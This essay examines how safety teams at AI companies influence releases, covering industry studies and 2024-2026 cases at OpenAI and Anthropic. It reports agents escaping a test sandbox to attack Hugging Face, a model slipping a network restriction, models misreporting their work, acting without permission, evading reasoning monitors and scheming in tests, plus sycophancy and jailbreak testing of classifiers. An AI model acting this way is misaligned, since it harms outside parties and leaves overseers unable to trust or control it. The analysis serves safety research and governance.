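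The standard of proof for changing a product could be very high. One intern worked for a company that made its money by keeping users engaged. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its products unchanged than by making them slightly harder to use. He never saw evidence that strong.

A hypothetical trial of the warfarin filter shows why. Suppose the company divides 20,000 users who ask about back pain into two equal groups and gives only one group the filter. Over a month, that group receives 500 dangerous answers and the other receives 900. If one in every 1,000 dangerous answers leads to serious bleeding, the company should expect about 0.5 cases in the first group and 0.9 in the second. Even with everyone's hospital records, it couldn't distinguish that difference from chance. But if the warnings annoyed people and the average number of messages per user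 fell from 20 to 19, the same trial would probably detect the drop. The product manager would then have a reliable measure of how much the filter reduced use, but almost no evidence of whether it prevented serious bleeding.

Collecting more data is a natural response. Measurement is also the part of the job that staff can finish without persuading the product team, and it gives them something to show at their next performance review. Over time, a team could put most of its effort into better metrics without anyone deciding that it should. Bromley and Powell predicted this kind of diversion, and Ali and colleagues think it happened in the companies they studied.

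Engineers also want numbers. When staff introduced tools that compare how well a model works for different groups, engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. Often there was no legal standard or agreed answer. Without a threshold, the product team can decide that any result is good enough.

More data is useful only if it could change a decision. The researcher found 36 dangerous answers in 400 conversations, which suggests a true rate of roughly 6% to 12% for conversations of that kind. If she tested 4,000 conversations and still found 9%, the range would narrow to about 8% to 10%. The narrower range wouldn't help if the manager would require a filter for any rate above 2%, or would launch whatever she found. She would do better to first ask the manager what result would change the decision.

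*Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 12 people who tested systems based on language models for demeaning or stereotyped portrayals of social groups. Some of them said they often gave a harm lower priority if they couldn't already see how to fix it. This saves time, but it can leave the harm unfixed, because teams are unlikely to look for a solution to a problem they haven't measured.

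### What 161 studies found

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of people working in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. The reviewers started with 45 studies they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. Two reviewers recorded each study's methods and findings, and the whole team helped group these into themes. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies, and only two studies ran controlled experiments.

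The most common complaint, made in more than 120 of the studies, was that companies gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than the rest of AI development. This hardly changed over the period. Staff lacked time, money and colleagues, and start-ups had more difficulty than large companies. More than 100 studies also found that guidelines and tools were too general for people to apply to the systems they were building.

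Other attitudes and practices improved. In the early studies, many developers had never thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some discovered bias only by accident. From about 2023, studies more often describe specialist jobs, regular fairness tests and standard documents. Some companies included good documentation in employees' performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

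These improvements are mostly in awareness, jobs, tools and procedures. In Ahlawat and colleagues' terms, the review is good evidence that companies have institutionalised more practices, but much weaker evidence that their products have improved. Deng and colleagues themselves warn that new roles, committees and documents can become symbolic if they don't affect decisions about products.

The figure of 120 studies shows that the complaint is widespread, but not how often a lack of priority stopped a particular fix. Most studies relied on what staff told researchers, and staff who care about a problem may overestimate how much attention it deserves. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included participants from Asia. The reviewers, most of whom work at Microsoft, had all published studies that qualified for the review, so they were partly assessing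 their own field.

Direct observation supports some of what the interviewees said. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours watching meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation in 2023. Its governance team had written templates and training materials and coached data scientists through them. One data scientist skipped the fairness section, and one team filled in its templates afterwards to satisfy clients. The subject came up only once, in passing, in the project meetings that the governance team attended. When the researchers asked another data scientist about possible concerns, they immediately said the project had none.

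This was a single organisation, but it shows that more support for the safety team isn't always enough. The governance team had plenty of material and was willing to help, but the people building the models didn't think it applied to them.

Nahar and colleagues then tried to change this with vivid fictional stories about harm from the participants' own systems. In a study of 29 practitioners, those who read the stories spent about ten times as long looking for harms as those who read plainer stories, and found more kinds of harm. The study didn't follow what happened to the products, so it doesn't show whether the extra attention improved them.

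### What did move products

Interviewees had also seen findings lead to changes. Required release reviews were one of the most useful tools. At one company that Ahlawat and colleagues studied, the review was optional at first, and staff had to keep asking product teams to take part. Once leaders made it compulsory, teams expected it and thought about possible harms in advance. Reviewers could demand essential changes before launch and schedule changes that would take longer for later versions.

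A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described reviews that began much earlier. Product teams completed an impact assessment at the start of development, and a committee had to approve any sensitive use. An early review makes a fix more likely because the fix takes less work at that stage. But it can't find a fault that appears only in the finished model, so a company also needs a later test.

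Some responsible-AI teams agreed on shared targets with product teams. In the warfarin example, the product manager's goals for the quarter could include reducing the rate of dangerous answers among real users to 1%. An engineer's week on the filter would then help the manager meet a goal instead of taking time away from the manager's other goals.

Other teams built their measures into standard testing tools. Engineers comparing two versions of a product saw the effects on fairness or toxicity next to the business results, so responsible-AI staff didn't have to approach each team separately. One engineer warned that including a measure was much easier than getting people to act on it. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often changes go ahead despite exceeding the agreed limit for bias. Similarly, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that companies should track each problem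 found in adversarial testing until they have fixed it and checked the fix, because otherwise the testing becomes a performance.

Staff also learned to present harms in ways that product teams already cared about:

| How staff present the harm | Why the product team acts | Where the argument is weak |
|---|---|---|
| A legal risk | The company could face a lawsuit or a fine | Harms that no law clearly covers |
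| A product defect | Users get a worse product and may leave | Harms to small groups, or to people who don't use the product |
| A public crisis | Bad publicity makes delay more costly | Harms that nobody has noticed yet |

Legal risk was the most effective at prompting change. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer says regulation requires a change, this overrides any disagreement among executives. According to Deng and colleagues, even the expectation of new rules has led companies to create roles and policies. Customer demand also helped in some companies, where work on explaining models' decisions gained support once customers asked for it.

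Arguments about product quality made the work sound less threatening. One woman avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. This framing can be honest. Product teams often feared that changes would make their models less accurate, but in Dave's experience this didn't happen.

Staff had more power during crises, at least for a while. An engineer who worked on the spread of false information said product teams cooperated more readily during elections and public unrest. A measure the engineer developed for one such period led to a broader, longer-term project on sensitive content.

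This evidence comes from practitioners' own accounts of what worked. The interview studies didn't compare similar products with and without a required review, and a company whose leaders insist on reviews may also be more willing to act on the findings. Still, the main suggestions fit the obstacles staff described. A required review gives staff some authority, and a shared target gives the product manager a reason to help.

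### Harms that fit none of the arguments

The same arguments limit what staff can get done. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if a problem carried no near-term legal risk and fixing it would clearly hurt the product, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

Work that helps small groups is harder to justify when the argument depends on the number of users. One engineer wanted to improve local content that helped people take part in civic life. The product team resisted because this content was too small a share of the platform to affect its main goals. Others said legal compliance had taken over their teams' time, leaving less for explaining how systems work or giving users more control over them. One of them felt the team was now doing the right thing for the company, but not for the people who would use its products.

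A narrow argument can also lead to a harmful fix. If a company wants to avoid offensive answers about a minority, the easiest solution may be to block any answer that mentions that group. This reduces the company's legal and publicity risk, but members of the minority can no longer get useful answers about themselves. Deng and colleagues report a similar concern, that arguments from profit and reputation can encourage companies to adopt fairness tools for publicity without dealing with the underlying harm.

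Safety staff learn what product teams will accept, and some ask for less as a result. This makes the share of a safety team's proposals that are accepted a misleading measure of its influence. Suppose a team thinks a product needs 20 changes, proposes only the 10 it expects the product manager to accept, and gets 9 of them. Its success rate is 90%, but the product has received only 45% of the changes the team thought necessary. Anyone judging the team's influence would also need to know which changes it decided not to propose.

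### What applies to frontier safety teams

Unlike frontier safety teams, most of the people in these studies did not work on the most capable general-purpose models. The two main studies had 25 and 26 interviewees, many of whom had worked on social media feeds, advertising or earlier kinds of machine learning. The interviewees mostly gave the responsible-AI side of each dispute. A product manager might have said a proposed fix was too expensive or wouldn't have worked, and the researchers had no way to check. Staff at other companies that acted on their findings may also have had less reason to talk to a researcher.

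Deng and colleagues say it is unclear how well the older findings apply to generative AI, and they call for studies inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some newer evidence suggests that at least the late testing has continued. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did adversarial testing of generative AI or closely related work. Testing often happened just before release. One outside tester said leaders had ordered his team to stop its attacks because they wanted the defending team to win. More than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience, and their companies may differ greatly from American frontier developers.

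Safety teams also seem likely to control how risks are measured but not how they are mitigated wherever people outside the team make the release decision. One example is Amazon's written policy for its frontier models, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). If a model exceeds a threshold for dangerous capabilities, the testing team reports this to senior leaders, including the head of the team that developed the model. Senior leaders then approve the mitigations and decide whether to release the model. The assessment found no clear mention of anyone whose job was to advise and challenge management on such decisions.

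But Amazon's policy also prohibits releasing a model publicly without safeguards. Most of the ethics staff interviewed had no such rule to rely on. A threshold set in advance also helps answer the engineers' question about what score is good enough. The document can't show whether leaders follow the policy under pressure.

Launch deadlines are probably an obstacle at frontier companies too, since these companies compete to release models quickly. Their safety teams may find it even harder to prove that they have prevented harm. A team that worked on bias could often point to users who were already getting worse results, but a team that succeeds in preventing a biological attack has no attack to point to. Product managers need little persuading that such an attack would be bad for the company, but they may doubt that it is likely.

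Some of the obstacles are probably smaller at frontier companies. Safety staff there are better known, and some train the models or build the filters themselves. In the warfarin example, a safeguards engineer might be able to add the missing brand name in an afternoon without asking a product manager for help. But if the only good solution were to remove medical advice from the chatbot or delay the launch by a month, the engineer would need the same permission that responsible-AI staff often failed to get.

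## Release decisions at frontier AI companies, 2024 to 2026

At OpenAI, senior leaders decide whether to release a model. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards the model needs before release. The leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Since 2024, several disputes have become public in enough detail to show who knew about a problem and what the company did about it. Most were at OpenAI. These disputes provide more direct evidence about frontier companies than interviews with people who worked on news feeds and advertising.

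### The Superalignment team's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and chief scientist of the company, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for this work over four years. Alignment researchers have to train and test large models many times, and they compete for chips with staff who build products.

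Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The same month, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, Fortune reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that its share of computing power had never come close to 20%.

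Later in 2024, OpenAI told US senators that it had always meant its commitment of computing power to cover safety work across the company, and that it was keeping the commitment. The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI promised the computing power to a problem rather than to one team and said it expected many teams to contribute. But that problem was how to align superintelligent systems. OpenAI's later wording would let the company count work such as a filter for today's chatbot, which does little to solve it.

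The promise was also smaller than many people assumed, because it covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI's total then tripled every year, the promised 20% would be only 0.7% of the total in July 2026. The four-year period ends in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the promise as worded.

If Fortune's sources were right, the team had an important problem but too few chips to study it, and the work stalled before it produced a finding that anyone could ignore. Nobody knows what the team would have discovered with more chips, or whether any product would have become safer. Leike's resignation is some evidence that he was sincere about the work, since he gave up a prominent job over the dispute, although he soon found a similar one at Anthropic.

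### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI published a fairly frank account of the decision the following week. Before the launch, the new version had done well on the company's usual tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk, but none of the tests they used to approve launches measured it. Leaders weighed the good results against the testers' concerns and chose to launch, a decision OpenAI later called wrong.

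Part of the problem came from training. OpenAI had started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which it believed had weakened another signal that limited flattery. People often like being told they are right, so ratings can rise while advice gets worse. The trial had the same weakness because it also measured what users liked.

The testers' impression was fairly weak evidence by itself. Suppose 10% of updates have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty ones and 30% of the others. If they feel uneasy about an update, the chance that it has a serious fault is about 23%:

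(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.23

A nearly one-in-four chance that such an update is bad easily justifies a few more days of testing before hundreds of millions of people get it, though cancelling all such updates would mostly mean cancelling good ones. Testing the model on a few dozen conversations in which the user was plainly wrong might have exposed the flattery.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy. It also said it would block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even if test results looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgement. This would give more influence to staff who were uneasy about a model, provided that leaders kept this commitment when a launch was close.

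Some of the safety work on GPT-5, OpenAI's next flagship model, improved the model only after its release. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI says that when it launched GPT-5 it was still working on better tests of how the model responds to people in mental or emotional distress. More than 170 mental health experts helped OpenAI improve the model, and on 3 October the company updated the default version in ChatGPT. By OpenAI's own measurements, the work reduced poor responses by 65% to 80%.

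OpenAI compared the update with the version of 15 August, seven weeks earlier. If usage stays steady, a fix that arrives seven weeks late still provides about 87% of the benefit it could have provided in its first year. That is a substantial success for the staff who made it, but the fix came too late for anyone who got a bad answer during a crisis in those seven weeks. OpenAI had known at launch that its testing in this area was unfinished.

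### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, The New York Times, 2026) describes emails in which two employees told top executives they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures.

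In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and it first said the agents had been looking for the test answers. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test. OpenAI paused some model development for two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

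The attack came from models that OpenAI was testing, not from a public product. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had left its customer safeguards off. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. The victims were outside OpenAI, so even a perfect safety report on its released products would have left out a danger to others. The test that caused this harm was itself safety work, since companies measure hacking ability partly to decide what precautions a model needs.

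Better monitoring would probably have helped, but an incident on 20 September suggests it might not have been enough. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, another OpenAI model got round a network restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. A monitor alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the training run did not stop until about two and a half hours later. An agent can do a lot of damage in that time unless software stops it automatically or somebody responds to the alert at once.

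Two ignored emails can't explain the whole problem, because other companies have had similar problems. Google, Meta and Anthropic have all disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of the company, told the Times that OpenAI had very bad security and sloppy training practices, but that its competitors were not much better.

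OpenAI later came to conclusions close to the employees' view. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the attack showed why the company should not rely on isolation alone, and that it now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external uses. A company spokesman told the Times that OpenAI took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but needed to move faster.

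The employees spoke anonymously, though Frenkel and colleagues saw the messages. Large companies receive many warnings, and reporters look for the ones that came true, so the executives' reply is more informative than the accuracy of the warning. As the Times describes it, the executives gave the launch schedule as their reason and did not argue that the risk was small or that monitoring would be useless.

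The same article describes a finding that did lead to a fix, though partly through personal contacts. The Objective-See Foundation, a security research non-profit, found a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations to someone who had already compromised the user's device. Its report made no progress in OpenAI's official programme until Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, contacted OpenAI's security chief and friends at the company. They were responsive, and OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid the foundation $500. A researcher without those contacts might have waited much longer.

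### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) in The Wall Street Journal. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

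It was also worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it carried on with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

These faults may be closely related to the model's strengths. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permitted task and stopping it from giving up on difficult work. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often than earlier models, so a company that judged it only by completed tasks would have seen a clear improvement.

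Every step seems to have worked in this case. Researchers tested for something important and found faults, leaders accepted their findings, and no customer used the model. The researchers also had two advantages over the GPT-4o testers, who had only an impression to report. They could show that the model had worse results than the previous one, and the faults were bad for business, because few companies want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then gives a false account of what it did.

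The timing probably also contributed to the decision to stop the launch. The Hugging Face attack had happened two months earlier. Alabama had opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. OpenAI had also just halted training of its most powerful models after the incident on 20 September. It is hard to know whether the same test results would have stopped a launch a year earlier.

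Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The objection applies even when the company decides well. If a finding stops a launch only because executives are willing to listen, a later finding may not stop one after the executives or the competition have changed.

### What changed before GPT-6.2 Astra

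OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it withheld GPT-6.1. It had planned to keep the same base model, look for the root cause of the faults and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access.

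OpenAI also changed its procedures after the Hugging Face attack. It began to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and introduced safety cases, though Rae and colleagues found that these have little research behind them even in older industries. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its isolated research systems, which directly tests for the kind of weakness the July attack exposed.

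According to the safety summary in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI found that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and responded by adjusting which high-risk requests it refuses.

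OpenAI seems to have corrected much, but not all, of what was wrong with GPT-6.1. The company had withheld GPT-6.1 partly because the model was less honest about its work than GPT-6 Astra. Seven weeks later it released a model that was still worse than GPT-6 Astra in at least one aspect of honest reporting. The remaining fault may have been much smaller, or OpenAI may have become more willing to accept it. Scores for all three models on the same tests would help show which explanation is right.

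thezvi argues that level scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading over time while the challenge gets harder. This is a reasonable worry about a model that often recognises tests. The error can also go the other way, though, as OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use showed.

The researchers' work stopped OpenAI from ever releasing GPT-6.1 to customers, and it may have made GPT-6.2 more honest. If OpenAI would have found and fixed the same faults soon after an October launch, most of the benefit came from customers using GPT-6 Astra instead of GPT-6.1 during those weeks. This benefit could still be large, because agents that act without permission can do serious damage in a few weeks.

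### Delays at Anthropic

The closest case at Anthropic involved an outside tester, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. Apollo examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 before the model's release in May 2025. That version schemed and deceived so often in the tests that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally. Anthropic published this advice in its launch report. It attributed much of the behaviour to a fault that it said it had largely fixed before launch. Apollo's finding drew attention to a serious problem, but Anthropic might well have fixed the fault anyway.

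Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarises a November Axios report in which Anthropic said it had postponed a stage of pre-training to strengthen safety. Pre-training comes early in development, when a model learns patterns from very large amounts of data. Anthropic had also temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access.

This could prevent harm that a release decision would come too late to stop, although it was not itself a release decision. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not remove the risk, and the Hugging Face attack had already shown this. The delay is weaker evidence about the influence of safety staff, because leaders could have ordered it in response to a researcher's finding, an incident at a competitor or pressure from the government.

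### Twelve launches and twelve safety reports

In October 2026, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and criticised the company in The Atlantic. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft the *Preparedness Framework* and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care he thought necessary.

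Robinson objected to the company's reliance on "iterative deployment", in which it releases systems and strengthens the safeguards when problems emerge. Mint quotes his view that this approach begins with "unimpeded optimism" about solving those problems. He wanted AI companies to draw on safety expertise from other fields. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He also wanted new science to be developed before companies build much more capable models, to ensure that those models make safe choices when nobody is watching.

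OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra supports this. But Robinson resigned after that decision, so he presumably knew about it and still thought the company was moving too fast. OpenAI also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

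Some of Robinson's colleagues agreed with him, at least in part. thezvi quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct" and thought that practices that had worked for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon defended iterative deployment as a "massive success", arguing that if AI has now become too dangerous to scale much further, the company will have learned this by releasing models step by step.

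Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, regretted having helped to spread the idea of learning from deployment. He still thinks companies should learn this way when they can't learn the same things otherwise. But he objects to releasing products with known flaws when this speeds up shipping and not learning. The GPT-4o update shows why this distinction is useful. OpenAI learned a lot from it, but a few more days of testing could probably have taught the company much the same thing without exposing the public to the fault.

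Robinson's experience also raises the question of whether his reports influenced any launches or only described them. A launch report comes out after leaders have decided to release the model, so readers can see what the company knew but can't easily tell whether that knowledge affected the launch.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the report on GPT-6 Astra that Robinson led, says that the model respected security boundaries better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. But it was also less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to try.

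OpenAI released the model and extended its monitoring to all external use of tools. The test results may have helped persuade leaders to pay for the extra monitoring, although OpenAI gives several reasons for it.

OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after the model's launch. According to the change log, staff clarified which tests they had built after training and added a fuller warning that an absence of observed failures does not prove that the model is reliable. Leaders approved the release without the new wording, though they may have known the facts behind it.

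The tests described in such reports can affect release decisions, since poor results on alignment tests kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. But OpenAI publishes the reports when it launches a model, so they are a biased sample of the tests. All 12 of Robinson's reports therefore cover only models whose results had not stopped a launch.

The prospect of publication may also lead a manager to fix a fault before outsiders can read about it, an effect that readers of the report would not see. Reports help outsiders put pressure on a company. For example, thezvi reads the GPT-6 Astra card as clear evidence that things were badly wrong. A report can therefore be useful even if leaders make the same decision they would have made without it.

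### Launch pressure, authority and work for show

The OpenAI cases broke down at different points in the chain:

| Case | Choice of work | Finding | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Aimed at a serious future risk | Limited by a lack of chips | Leaders refused more, by Fortune's account | Unknown |
| GPT-4o update | No launch test for sycophancy | Testers felt uneasy | Leaders launched | Withdrawal began after three days |
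| Warnings about monitoring | Staff identified a serious weakness | Executives received it | Tests continued on schedule | Models later attacked outsiders |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Staff tested honesty and permission | Clear decline from the previous model | Leaders withheld it | No customer used it |

In the three failures, leaders had the authority to prevent or reduce the problem and chose not to use it, but their reasons seem to have differed. The executives' reply to the two employees is the clearest evidence of launch pressure, and Robinson's account supports it. With GPT-4o, OpenAI blamed its trust in favourable numbers, so better measurement might have changed the decision even without more time. The Superalignment dispute was about how to divide scarce chips between future safety and current products.

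None of these cases includes good evidence that safety staff were working for show. The testers reported their doubts, the two employees challenged top executives, and the researchers who examined GPT-6.1 Astra presented unfavorable findings about a model that was almost ready. The promise of computing power comes closest, because it helped OpenAI look committed to safety in 2023. But the company's leaders made that promise, not the safety staff, and the team's head complained that it lacked computing power.

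Career rewards could still have influenced other people in these cases. An executive whose reputation depends on timely launches has a personal reason to keep tests on schedule, although no public evidence shows that this motivated the executives who answered the emails. Employees may also stay silent to protect their jobs. Mint reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers for breaking rules on sensitive information. Even if the dismissals were justified, they may make colleagues more cautious about speaking up.

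Public cases are also a poor guide to how often safety staff succeed. Suppose safety staff object to 40 releases, and leaders accept 30 of the objections and reject 10. If half of the rejected objections become public but only a tenth of the accepted ones do, newspapers will report five failures and three successes, a failure rate of 63% when the true rate is 25%. A company has some reason to publicise its successes, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but a fault that engineers fix before launch rarely makes the news.

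The same bias affects which causes of failure become visible. A safety researcher who is overruled by executives may resign or talk to a journalist, whereas a year spent on a benchmark that nobody uses usually causes no dispute. These cases are therefore fairly good evidence that executives sometimes override sound warnings, but they provide little evidence about how common it is for safety work to be done for show.

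## Tests that separate effective safety work from display

Useless safety work seldom causes a public dispute, so somebody has to look for it deliberately. Five tests can help:

- trace a project's output to a change in a live system
- ask before a study which result would change which decision
- remove the safeguard and measure the difference
- have people who did not build the safeguard measure it on fresh cases
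- compare incidents in use before and after the change

Each test can be fooled, and they work best together.

### A gain of 35 points or 5

Suppose a safety team builds a filter to stop a chatbot from helping with fraud. On the team's own benchmark of fraudulent requests, the chatbot gives harmful answers to 40% without the filter and 5% with it. The team reports a gain of 35 percentage points. When another group writes fresh requests, the rate falls only from 40% to 30%. The filter also covers only half of the chatbot's traffic. If the fresh requests represent the fraudulent requests in both halves, the overall rate with the filter in place is

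0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 40% = 35%

| Where the rate comes from | Without the filter | With the filter | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's benchmark | 40% | 5% | 35 points |
| Fresh requests that pass through the filter | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| All traffic, half of it filtered | 40% | 35% | 5 points |

The filter's gain in deployment is 5 points, a seventh of the 35 points reported on the benchmark. Extending the filter to all traffic would raise the deployed gain to 10 points. Making it work as well on fresh requests as on the benchmark would raise the gain to 17.5 points, even with half the traffic uncovered. The team should therefore probably improve the filter first, although its benchmark results suggest there is little left to improve.

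### Tracing the output to a live system

Tracing a project requires its output, the company's log of product changes, and the settings that show where each change is running. An evaluator can follow the output forward to a product change, or start with a recent change and work back to the research behind it. In the example, the settings might show that the filter runs in the company's own app but not in the service that other businesses use to build their products. That would halve the gain the team could claim, from 35 points to 17.5. Tracing would not show how badly the filter does on new requests.

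A trace may also end in a report that nobody acted on, or in a change that engineers later reversed. Either outcome is a bad sign for a project meant to fix the current product, though not for long-term research. A team could game the test by adding a sentence to the chatbot's instructions after every study. Engineers may also have planned the change before the study began, so the dates need to be checked.

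### Asking what a result would change

Before a study begins, the researcher and the decision-maker can write down what decision each possible result would lead to. Suppose the product manager agrees to extend the filter to the rest of the traffic if it cuts harmful answers by at least 20 points. The benchmark result would justify the extension, but the result on fresh requests would not. Anyone who notices in advance that the choice of test could change the decision has a good reason to pay for testing on fresh requests.

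A study whose results would not change the manager's plans is worth doing only if a regulator or another team can name a decision of their own that the results might change.

A manager can get around this test by setting a threshold that no plausible result will reach, or by agreeing to a reasonable one and ignoring it when the launch is close. Comparing the written commitments with later decisions should expose both after a few launches.

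### Removing the safeguard

In a removal test, engineers run the same requests through the system with the safeguard on and off. They count harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests, and measure how much computing power each setting uses. They can test dangerous subjects on a private copy so that the public never gets an unprotected model.

The removal test is the best of the five for showing cause. If the company had released a better-behaved model in the same week as the fraud filter, a comparison with the previous month would measure their combined effect. Switching off only the filter isolates its effect. But the result depends on which requests are used. The test would confirm the full 35 points on the team's benchmark, but would find only 5 on fresh requests drawn from all traffic.

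Testing safeguards one at a time can also give misleading results when they overlap. Suppose two filters each block the same 90% of harmful answers. Removing either one lets no more harmful answers through, so an engineer who tested them separately might conclude that both were useless. Removing both would show their combined effect. A company might still keep the second filter in case attackers learn to get past the first.

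### Fresh cases from other people

Independent testers need access to the deployed system, a rule for grading its answers, and enough requests that its builders have never seen. With 100 requests in each group, a true gain of 10 points could easily appear as anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 23. With 1,000 in each group, the range narrows to a gain of about 6 to 14 points.

If a filter performs much worse on fresh requests than on the benchmark, this suggests that the team fitted it to the benchmark. Similar performance on both is reassuring only if the fresh requests resemble real use. Testers who copy the style of the old benchmark will reproduce its gaps. Fresh requests also become less useful as a test once the builders have seen them, because the builders can then train the filter on them.

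### Incidents before and after

The last test uses records of harm in real use, such as complaints, suspended accounts or a random sample of conversations that staff review. Suppose users send 10,000 fraudulent requests a month. The filter should cut harmful answers from 4,000 to 3,500. If requests then grow by a fifth, harmful answers rise to 4,200, and the filter appears to have made things worse. The company should therefore compare the share of requests that get harmful answers as well as the total.

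Companies often add a safeguard after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably have been better anyway. If the rate falls from 40% to 35% in the half of the traffic without the filter and from 40% to 25% in the half with it, the filter probably accounts for 10 points of the 15-point drop and something else for the other 5. The comparison is weaker if the two halves have very different users, or if fraudsters move from one to the other.

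### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are filters designed mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, pass several of these tests. Staff write a constitution for the classifiers, separate from the one about Claude's character, with rules about what to allow and what to block. A model generates example conversations from these rules, and engineers train the classifiers on those conversations. In the original design, one classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

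*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a prototype classifier built to protect a model from jailbreaks. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on nearly all harmful requests in a subject. About 183 people took an active part. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none of them got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but because of a fault in how engineers had connected the classifier to the rest of the system, which a test of the classifier alone would have missed.

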